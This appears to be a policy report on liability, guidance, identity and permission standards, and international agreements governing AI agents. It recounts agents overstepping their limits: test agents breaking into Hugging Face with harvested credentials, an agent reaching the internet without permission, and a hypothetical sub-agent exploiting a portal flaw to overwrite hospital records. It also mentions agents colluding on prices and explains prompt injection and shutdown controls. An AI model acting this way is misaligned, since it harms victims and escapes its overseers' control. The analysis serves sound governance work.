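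The new rules cover products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. Member states have until 9 December to write the new directive into national law. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Until national law implements the directive, a claimant generally can't rely on it against a private company.

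A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from software within their control, including updates. If a defective component made the product defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the product's maker.

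The directive also makes proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose evidence, and if the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the defendant proves otherwise. This would help someone who can't explain why a model took a particular action.

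The directive may suit agents better than chatbots in one respect. It doesn't treat information as a product, so a chatbot's maker could argue that the directive doesn't cover bad advice. But when an agent deletes a family's photographs, the software causes the damage by running, and the preamble expressly recognises that software can cause harm this way.

Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence should usually fail when an agent exceeds its instructions, because developers know that agents do this, but it might succeed for rarer faults. Countries can exclude the defence, as Finland does. Manufacturers are also exempt if they never put the product on the market or into service, which could protect the developer of an unreleased research model.

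The largest limit is that only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss doesn't count, so neither the unwanted Davos sponsorship nor Hugging Face's costs would qualify.

Companies must therefore rely mainly on contract and negligence. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The European Commission withdrew it in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. The Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to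 the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

### A hospital's claim across three countries

Suppose a German dealer in used medical equipment uses an AI agent to buy stock. An Irish hospital sells old scanners through an online portal where the dealer has an account. The agent needs the scanners' service histories, so it hires a sub-agent run by a company in Singapore and gives it the dealer's login. The sub-agent finds serial numbers that don't match and uses a security flaw to get from the portal into the hospital's main database. It tries to correct the numbers there and overwrites parts of 3,000 patient records. The hospital spends €400,000 restoring them.

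In nearly all EU countries, the Rome II Regulation determines which law governs a negligence claim. The general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so Irish law would normally govern a claim for damage in Ireland, regardless of where the agents were running. The portal's terms may specify which law governs contract claims.

The hospital could sue the dealer in Ireland or Germany, and German courts would generally enforce an Irish judgment. An Irish court could probably hear a claim against the Singapore company too. But if that company had no assets in the EU, the hospital would need a Singapore court to enforce the judgment. That court might refuse if the company had not been present in Ireland and had not taken part in the case. The hospital could instead sue in Singapore, where the court would use its own rules to decide which country's law applied.

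| Possible defendant | Basis for a claim | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| German dealer | Breach of the portal's terms, or negligence in letting the agent share its login | The terms may say nothing about agents, or the dealer may not have been able to foresee the damage |
| Singapore company | Negligence in running an agent that could change records unchecked | The judgment may be impossible to enforce |
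| Developers of the underlying models | Negligence in training or testing | The cause may have been the tools or permissions |
| Maker of the portal | Breach of contract, or negligence over the security flaw | The contract may limit damages, or the hospital may not have installed an update |

The hospital's best claim is probably against the dealer for breach of contract. If the terms make account holders responsible for everything done with their login, the hospital doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An American case shows the value of such terms. The Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's attempt to use anti-hacking law against hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn's site, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment, according to Ropes & Gray.

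Without a contract, the hospital would have to persuade a court that the dealer owed it a duty of care. It might also have to show that corrupted data counts as damage to property, because courts are much more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases. Its server logs might show only the dealer's login and an address in Singapore. To establish anything more, it would need the messages between the two agents and the Singapore company's records. The directive's disclosure rule wouldn't help, because the hospital is not a natural person and used the data professionally.

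Once Ireland had implemented the directive, a patient who received the wrong dose because of a corrupted record could have a claim under it against the sub-agent's manufacturer, provided the sub-agent was on the EU market. The manufacturer couldn't reduce its liability by pointing out that the hospital should also have noticed the mistake. If the hospital compensated the patient, national law might let it take over the patient's claim and recover the compensation, though not the €400,000.

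### What states owe each other

International law might let Ireland complain to Singapore, but it wouldn't give the hospital a claim against the company. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that existing law already covers some harm from agents. States must not use agents to violate another state's sovereignty, for example by causing physical damage within its borders. States also "arguably" have a duty of due diligence to take care when they let others develop and deploy agents on their territory.

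States' duty of due diligence predates AI. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A state can meet a duty of due diligence by making reasonable efforts, even if they fail.

This duty applies to private agents only indirectly. Just Security accepts that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, but argues that the state should try to prevent or limit the harm, whether it comes from malfunction or misuse and whether the victim is a government, a company or an individual. Ireland would therefore have to show that Singapore failed to take reasonable care. It would almost certainly lose a case over one unexpected error by one company's sub-agent, since state responsibility usually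 covers foreseeable harm. Its case would be much stronger if it had warned Singapore that the company's agents were entering hospitals and Singapore had done nothing.

Due diligence is therefore more useful for requiring a state to respond to a known danger than for requiring it to test agents in advance. Even the duty to respond is uncertain, because states disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace, and the UN's norms for responsible behaviour there are voluntary. Enforcement is also weak, because there is no central enforcer and the Security Council is often deadlocked. An injured state can impose countermeasures such as sanctions, but it can go to an international court only if that court has jurisdiction.

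### Whether ordinary liability is enough

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic legal tools for dealing with harm from AI-driven products. Courts can apply these general standards to new technology without waiting for a legislature to define an agent, and companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier argues that users will benefit if such liability makes Google invest until harmful errors are extremely rare.

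*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) is more doubtful. Tort law relies on how much the user controls an AI's output and how well the developer can foresee its uses and harms, and agents weaken both. Yao argues that the law already has ways to divide responsibility among people who act together, and that these can also apply to people and agents. This approach may well work between a user and a developer when there is a good log, but it is less convincing for the hospital, which would have to reconstruct a chain that runs through at least four companies.

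The threat of damages can prevent harm, so the objection that liability acts too late is only partly right. But the threat is weak against a small company that could cause far more damage than it could pay for. If a €5 million claim would bankrupt the company, a €500 million claim is little more of a deterrent. People are also unlikely to sue over hundreds of minor intrusions that each cost a few euros to fix, even if the intrusions are signs of a serious problem.

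A victim also has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward. An operator with less to lose might have stayed silent. Rules that require logs, or identifiers that link an agent to its operator, would make ordinary lawsuits more effective.

The EU directive depends on safety rules. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. Under the preamble, this includes products that lack legally required logging. An agent outside the AI Act's high-risk uses has fewer requirements to break, so people it harms are less able to rely on this presumption. The case for having both liability and safety rules is therefore stronger than the case for either alone.

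Harm that crosses borders is harder to address through national reform. The directive lets victims sue an importer or authorised representative in the EU when the manufacturer is abroad, but a sub-agent that another agent hires online may have neither. The EU could require foreign operators to appoint a representative or carry insurance, but the operators least likely to pay damages are also the least likely to comply. Victims would still need courts in the operators' home countries to help them obtain evidence and enforce judgments.

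## Guidance and technical standards written for agents

Since January 2026, several governments have published guidance specifically on AI agents. Most of it is voluntary, but it can affect lawsuits, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what regulators advised. A law that requires agents to have identifiers or keep logs can't work well until engineers agree on what an identifier or a log contains.

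### What governments have published

Singapore's digital minister launched IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Companies don't have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

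IMDA asks companies to decide whether a task suits an agent before they build one. They should consider how much damage a mistake could do, whether they could undo it, and how much untrusted material the agent will read. Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests this way. Its agent handles password resets and other easily reversible requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

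IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. A company that doesn't want an agent to delete files should withhold the tool for deleting them, instead of telling the model not to use it. IMDA also recommends human approval before irreversible steps, and suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to review. If they rarely overrule it, they may be approving everything without looking, or the agent may make few mistakes. A company would have to plant errors to tell the difference.

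In May, IMDA added a section on multi-agent systems, which covers the miscoordination, conflict and collusion that Hammond and colleagues describe. IMDA advises companies to test agents individually and together, but acknowledges that this gets harder when agents cross company boundaries.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains how the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to organisations that use agents to process personal data. Britain's data regulator had already published a similar analysis, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The Spanish guidance adds no duties beyond those the GDPR already imposes. It doesn't cover private use at home or agents that handle no personal data, so it might not apply at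 all to an agent that shut down a pumping station by mistake.

AEPD's most concrete advice is the "rule of 2", which began in 2021 as a rule for browser security and which Meta, among others, adapted to agents. An agent that works without human supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes material that nobody has checked, such as incoming email
- it has access to sensitive information
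- it takes actions automatically, such as sending messages or changing records

An agent that answers all incoming email and can open any company file has all three. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to reply with the payroll, and the agent might comply. The company could have a person approve each reply, keep the agent away from sensitive files, or let it read only material from secure sources. AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security, since an agent can satisfy it and still make decisions from outdated or biased data.

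The rule can also fail if a company applies it separately to each agent in a group. Suppose one agent reads the email, another searches the payroll and a third sends replies. Each has only one of the properties, but if they pass text to each other, the group has all three. The company should therefore apply the rule to the whole group. AEPD does address some dealings between agents, recommending that they verify each other's identity and give each other privileges only within workflows the organisation has approved.

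In the United States, NIST is working on voluntary guidelines. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into how agents can prove their identity to people and to each other. The initiative is partly industrial policy, since its stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, although those are the agents a company most needs to identify. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the draft received more than 600 responses, and the demonstration was still only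 planned in November.

China has the most extensive plans. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the country's policy of 8 May and sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way." The policy calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies mainly on self-assessment and the rules of online platforms. It also includes plans for research on collaboration between agents and on resolving conflicts between them. But many clauses direct agencies to "study" or "explore" something, so a company can't yet tell from the policy exactly what it must do.

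Binding Chinese rules have already led companies to withdraw some agents. ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom agents in their chatbots before rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July, according to Chen's *Are we human?* (2026). Those rules concern how an AI relates to its users, so they don't directly address an agent that quietly moves money. In September, the government issued the third version of its AI safety framework. *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) reproduces expert comment on it. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a voluntary convention on agents. Its eight measures range from trust systems and security to faster adoption in manufacturing (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026).

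### From guidance to shared infrastructure

Guidance like Singapore's helps a company run its own agents, but it doesn't give a hotel in Rome a way to check whom an unknown agent works for or whether the agent is authorized to spend €3,000. The hotel and the agent's operator need to use the same technical system for those checks.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed part of such a system in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An ID would belong to one instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and would let others look up information such as whom to contact if the system malfunctions. They considered IDs most justified where a system can have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, extended the idea to shared protocols and systems outside the agents. These would link actions to agents and their users,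 shape how agents interact, and help people detect and undo harm. The paper compares them with HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites.

In this invented example, an architecture firm in Porto needs 500 brochures at a trade fair in Milan on Friday. It gives its agent a budget of €900. The agent hires a Milan printer's agent, which in turn hires a courier's agent to deliver the boxes.

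### An identifier tied to a principal

The printer first needs to know that the agent works for the architects. A registry could give the agent an identifier and a certificate, which links the identifier to the firm and to a public key. The software around the model holds the matching secret key. When the agent makes contact, the printer's software sends a random number, the agent's software signs it with the secret key, and the printer's software checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who has copied the certificate can't produce the signature without the secret key.

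China's new standard for connecting agents works broadly along these lines. *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), an explanation from the industry ministry, MIIT, describes registration providers that verify each agent, then issue it credentials and a unique code. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The press has called the codes "digital ID cards", as in Cao's *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (2026).

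A standard also has to define what counts as one agent. The firm might run the same software 40 times a day for different employees, and replace the model in spring. IMDA wants each agent to have a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and a record of the capacity in which it acts. Booth and colleagues ask whether the information attached to an identity should be permanent or last only for one task. It is probably best to have both, with a permanent identifier for the operator and a temporary one for each run. The certificate should also name the model version, so that a test of the old model doesn't appear to cover the new one.

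The printer can use an agent's identifier to find out whom to bill or sue, but not whether the agent is competent or whether the firm has allowed it to buy anything.

### Permissions that shrink

Many online services handle permission with OAuth, a standard in which a user gives an application a token that grants access to particular functions. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, also uses OAuth. But IMDA points out that current systems usually have fixed permissions and are designed for a single user. They do not work well for an agent that serves several people with different rights, or that creates sub-agents.

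IMDA recommends that permissions be narrow, limited in time and non-transferable, and that people be unable to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. An agent can still delegate by requesting a new, smaller permission for its sub-agent instead of passing on its own. The architects' agent is allowed to read all the firm's marketing files and spend €900. It gets permission for the printer's agent to read one brochure and spend €700 by Thursday evening. The printer's agent then gets permission for the courier's agent to read the delivery address and spend €80. Nobody hands over a login, so the courier's agent can't do what the Singapore sub-agent did with the hospital's portal.

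To control total spending, the payment service has to keep one balance for the whole task and subtract every sub-agent's spending from it. Shrinking each permission is not enough. If the architects' agent gave three printers' agents a limit of €900 each, they could spend €2,700 in total without any of them exceeding its limit.

An agent's access to information is harder to limit than its spending. Booth and colleagues ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than any of the parts. An agent with access to staff calendars and a floor plan could work out when an office will be empty. A system that checks each file separately would not detect this risk, and no one has a general solution.

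The check should also happen outside the model, which might misapply its limits or be manipulated into ignoring them. One of IMDA's case studies is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent for its payroll. Each month the head of personnel issues a credential that limits which records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that exceed those limits. The agent never receives the salaries or bank details, so nobody can get it to reveal them.

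### Records of actions

The log of the brochure order might contain these entries.

| Time | Who acts | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Architects' agent | Authorises the printer's agent to read one file and spend up to €700 | Accepted, within the €900 budget |
| 9:04 | Printer's agent | Charges €560 for printing | Accepted, €140 left |
| 9:06 | Printer's agent | Authorises the courier's agent to read the address and spend up to €80 | Accepted |
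| 9:07 | Courier's agent | Charges €65 for delivery | Accepted |
| 9:09 | Courier's agent | Requests the architects' client list | Refused, and the firm receives an alert |
| 9:11 | An employee of the firm | Stops the task | The system cancels all remaining permissions |

Each entry would also need the agent's identifier, the principal, the permission used and a task number that all three companies share. Without the task number, the courier's log would record a delivery for a printer in Milan but nothing connecting it to Porto.

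Booth and colleagues ask how to make such logs tamper-proof. A common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone later changes the 9:09 entry, the codes after it no longer match. A dishonest operator could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator also has to deposit the latest code regularly with an outsider. This exposes changes to the log, but not events the operator never recorded. The printer's and the payment service's logs help with that, because an event would have to be missing from all the logs to go unnoticed.

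A log shows what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. AEPD suggests keeping the inputs, intermediate data and random settings behind a decision so that the organisation can run it again. Rerunning the decision is more useful than reading a written explanation, provided the same model is still available. Inspectors could use such records to check whether a country or company is complying with an agreement.

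### Stopping an agent and its sub-agents

AEPD recommends "circuit breakers", software that automatically stops an agent when, for example, it gets into an endless loop or begins to read data in bulk. IMDA says agents should refuse to act if the person who should approve an action can't be reached. Both measures work well within one company. But in the brochure order, stopping the architects' agent would not stop the courier's agent, which runs on another company's servers and may have no record of the architects.

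One way to stop all three agents is to send a message down the chain. The architects' system cancels the printer's permission, and the printer's system cancels the courier's. This is quick, but it fails if one company's server is down or doesn't act on the message. Another way is to issue permissions that expire after, say, ten minutes unless the firm's system renews them. The courier's agent then loses its access within ten minutes even if no message arrives. But a short fault in the renewal system would also stop agents that were working properly. A standard should probably require both methods, with shorter expiry times for payments than for reading a public website.

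Under China's standard, registration providers can suspend or revoke an agent's identity. That should prevent new connections with the agent, but MIIT describes no procedure for recalling work that the agent has already given to others. Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If the agent is stopped at 9:11, the firm has already paid €625 and the printer may have started printing. A stop command therefore needs rules on which steps to cancel, which to finish and who pays, and these are partly questions of contract law.

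None of this would have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they used credentials they had collected and software flaws. Cancelling an agent's permissions works only if it has no other way in, so the developer must also be able to shut down the computers the agent runs on.

### Messages between agents

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages between the printer's and the courier's agents, and signatures show that nobody has changed them. Each message also needs a unique number and an expiry date. Otherwise someone could record the order for 500 brochures and send it again.

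These methods don't protect against bad instructions from a genuine agent. Suppose the courier's agent asked for the client list at 9:09 because it had read a web page about parking near the trade fair that contained hidden instructions for agents to collect customer data. This attack is called prompt injection. The agent's signature was valid and its request arrived unaltered, so only the narrow permission prevented the theft.

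IMDA advises companies to have agents communicate in fixed formats instead of free text, and to limit the memory that agents share. A form with fields for an address, a weight and a price leaves little room for a hidden command. But much of an agent's usefulness comes from handling requests that don't fit a form, so companies will probably keep some free text, and some risk of hidden commands will remain.

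### Who is writing the standards

The finished work mostly concerns how agents connect. MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which handles messages between agents, are public and in use, although MIIT argues that neither has become a common standard or fully meets the industry's needs. China's own standard, GB/Z 185-2026, has seven parts, which cover identity codes, credentials, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and the use of tools. More than 70 companies helped write it. The prefix "GB/Z" marks it as a technical guide, so companies don't have to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it.

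Most other projects are at an early stage. A community group at the W3C (2024), which develops standards for the web, is working on how agents find each other, negotiate roles and prove their identity across organisations. Specifications from such groups are not official W3C standards. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Sun and Zhang (2026) submitted *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* in February, but the draft had no formal standing and was due to expire in August. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, has started an industry association for agent protocols, including those for identity and authorisation. According to Geopolitechs, Huawei and Lenovo are members, and the association wants to work with the W3C and the IETF towards global standards.

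The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has had a focus group on agents since July 2026. ITU focus groups do preparatory work for standards but can't adopt them. ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, already have a standard for how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001. But certification under it doesn't give one company's agent a way to check the permissions of another company's agent.

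The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight. These will have more legal effect than the others, because once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a system which follows it meets the corresponding requirements. But delays in this work were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, and agents outside the Act's high-risk categories won't have to meet the standards.

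### Objections to identifiers and shared protocols

A single identifier that followed a person's agent everywhere could connect a pharmacy order, a hotel booking and a donation to a political party. Logs raise privacy concerns too. AEPD notes that they can hold data about an agent's users and about people who have nothing to do with the task, and that people may have a right to see what the logs contain about them. A government that ran the only registry could also use it for surveillance.

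Engineers can reduce this risk to privacy. An agent could show each website a different identifier, along with a certificate that a known operator vouches for the agent and that it may spend up to €200. The website would learn the user's name only if necessary, and a court could order the operator to reveal the name after an incident. But somebody still holds the list that connects identifiers to people, and thieves can steal it. Chan and colleagues therefore seem right to suggest concentrating on high-impact settings. An agent that opens bank accounts needs a registered identity, but one that reads public web pages at a normal speed doesn't.

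Large companies may also use standards to keep out competitors. They can afford to pay engineers for years of committee work, and they own many of the services that agents want to use. A shopping site could accept only agents from a registry whose fees or conditions exclude small developers, and call this a security measure. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows that platforms already have reasons to block other companies' agents. Governments could require several registries, fees that reflect costs, and a right of appeal for rejected developers. These measures would help, but a site could still refuse agents under its own terms of service, and competition law would have to address those refusals.

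I think the most important objection for lawmakers is that a protocol for connecting agents isn't a safety standard. Two sellers' agents could identify themselves correctly, stay within their permissions, sign every message and still agree to keep prices high. MIIT expects its standard to reduce integration costs and speed up adoption. That would mean more contact between agents, which the experiments described earlier show can make their behaviour worse. A safety standard would have to set requirements that a connection protocol leaves open, such as the largest payment an agent may make without approval, how quickly an operator must be able to stop it, and which tests a whole group of agents must pass.

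Still, a safety standard would need the connection layer, because a limit on payment size can't be enforced if nobody can tell which agent is paying. IMDA suggests that companies use MCP for control, since it sits between an agent and the systems it uses and can filter sensitive data or log each request. Malicious operators won't register their agents, but banks and hospitals could refuse to deal with unregistered ones, which would at least limit what those agents can do without breaking in.

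This works across borders only if registries recognise each other. If a European bank can't check a Chinese agent's identity code, it must either refuse all such agents or accept them unidentified. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could divide agents into two separate systems, but suggests that countries could still agree on basics such as logging, permissions and safety protocols. A private standards body can write a common format for these, but it can't oblige a foreign registry to say who is behind an agent that has caused harm.

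## What states and companies have already agreed

Registries in different countries will recognise each other's agents only if governments or companies arrange it. So far, most of their agreements are general statements about advanced AI. Some of these cover training and internal use, where national laws are weakest, but other governments and victims have almost no way to enforce them.

### Who signed the Paris Declaration

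On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories are:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
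- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs
- **Research and civil society groups:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

This list combines two official versions. The one from Canada's prime minister, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six states. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI and the four groups. The French and Dutch versions, unlike the Canadian one, list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but no version describes a procedure for it.

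*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions. No Chinese companies signed either. Google's absence is a serious gap because Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has disclosed that its models entered outside systems during testing. The declaration remains open to new signatures.

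### What the signatories promised

The declaration mixes promises with much weaker phrases, such as "recognize the value of" and "exploring whether".

| Subject | Firm commitment | Only recognised or explored |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Set up a common framework for testing models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format; create a public repository | The part that existing networks of evaluators can play |
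| Accountability | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | The need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers' conduct | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; build shutdown mechanisms; work on a governance structure with independent oversight | The danger of people removing a model's safeguards; the importance of real-time monitoring |
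| Incidents | Share information, report and run early warning systems, in general terms | The value of classifying incidents the same way and sharing them in time; whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Nothing |

The common evaluation framework will focus on two kinds of risk. The first is misuse, such as hacking or making chemical and biological weapons, and the second is risk from "growing autonomy or model misalignment", including loss of control. The declaration never uses the word "agents", and the second category is the closest it comes to addressing them. Publishing results in a standard format would help outsiders compare companies. But the framework is for evaluating frontier models, so signatories could satisfy it by testing each model alone. Vaid's experiments on cheating showed that such tests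 can reveal little about a group. The signatories also set no deadline, and they can withhold whatever they consider sensitive.

The accountability promise of "strict compliance" depends on what standards a national authority has adopted. Companies that operate in France or Finland already have to comply with the AI Act. In the United States, federal guidance on agents is mostly voluntary, so the American signatories have promised to follow US standards that largely don't exist. The declaration also refers to responsibility for everyone in the AI "ecosystem", but it gives specific tasks only to governments and developers of frontier models, and not to a company that sells orchestration software or a hotel chain that builds a recruitment agent.

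The shutdown commitment is the most useful one for agents. Developers promise to build mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop a model's operations, including during training and internal use. This promise plainly covers unreleased models, while lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act's reporting duty does.

However, the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. If a customer runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer can't switch it off. The declaration also doesn't specify when a developer must use the mechanism or how fast it has to work, so a developer could keep the promise and still let an agent spend a week inside another company's network. OpenAI could have stopped its tests before its agents reached Hugging Face, but the managers who could have done so did not understand the warning signs.

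The commitment on outside evaluation is weaker still. Developers promise to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. A company could probably let evaluators examine only a few days of an incident, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research, without breaking this promise.

The signatories chose good categories of incident. They mention "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. These would include an agent reaching the internet without permission, as one did at OpenAI on 26 May. The American laws on critical safety incidents mostly wouldn't cover such an event because nobody was hurt. But the signatories only recognise the value of sharing information about these incidents, and don't specify who should receive it or by when.

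The promise to whistleblowers is clearer, but only governments made it, and the US government did not sign. It would help an engineer in London who thinks managers are ignoring a dangerous test result, but many of the people who run such tests work in California. California's SB 53 separately protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

Suppose an agent breaks into a Norwegian hospital's network while a Canadian developer is testing it. Both countries signed the declaration. If the developer signed too, it should have a way to stop the agent, but the text does not require it to tell the hospital or either government about the break-in within a set time. Canada has also made no specific promise to obtain the agent's logs if Norway asks for them.

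CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies including Google and Meta had at least promised to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The Paris text cites those commitments as groundwork but doesn't turn them into a common limit. Still, public promises can have indirect legal effects. If a signatory had no means of stopping an agent during a test, a court might consider the broken promise when deciding whether the company had been careless.

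### The call led by Finland and Norway

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Paris Declaration cites (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The President of Finland published the text on 21 September 2026, with the two leaders' names first (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Press reports in October described it as an initiative by Finland and Norway, backed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

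The number of countries that signed the call depends on the date and on how one counts. The original text has 22 signatures, from leaders of 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the total a day later at 21 countries and the Commission. The call is open to more leaders, which may explain the higher number in October.

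The call's first signatories include Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call is geographically broader than the Paris Declaration, although France, Japan and the United Kingdom were not among its first signatories. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts.

The leaders ask for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
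- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The signatories have agreed only that the UN's members should consider creating a monitoring body. The text gives no budget, location or date for one.

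The call is stronger than the Paris Declaration on evaluation. It would make testing mandatory, while the developers in Paris promised to support outside evaluation only where appropriate. In place of the institution proposed in the call, the Paris Declaration offers only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Paris text is weaker probably because it needed companies' consent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted it, while no company signed the call.

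The Hugging Face incident happened during a test before deployment, so making such tests mandatory would not have prevented it. Rules for agents also have to cover how developers run their tests, including whether the agents can reach the internet and who is watching. In their call, the leaders mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, but none of their three requests deals specifically with containment during testing.

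Convening states when AI reaches a capability threshold has a similar weakness. If the threshold applies to a single model, a group of agents could do more than the model did in its tests without triggering a meeting. The convening institution would need thresholds for whole systems, or the power to call a meeting after an incident.

### The Security Council and the UN's scientific panel

Two days after the call, on 23 September, the UN Security Council held a ministerial briefing on AI and international security. France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed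 a government database of health statistics.

All four outside experts who addressed the Council wanted better incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that states notify each other of incidents significant to global security. He also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

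Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made the proposal most specific to agents. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. A full trace would help a victim more than a developer's summary, but a requirement to share it is harder to agree on because traces can contain private data, passwords and instructions for repeating an attack. A workable version might require companies to send the full trace to the victim and a security agency, and publish an edited one. The Paris Declaration, which Hugging Face signed seven weeks later, doesn't mention traces.

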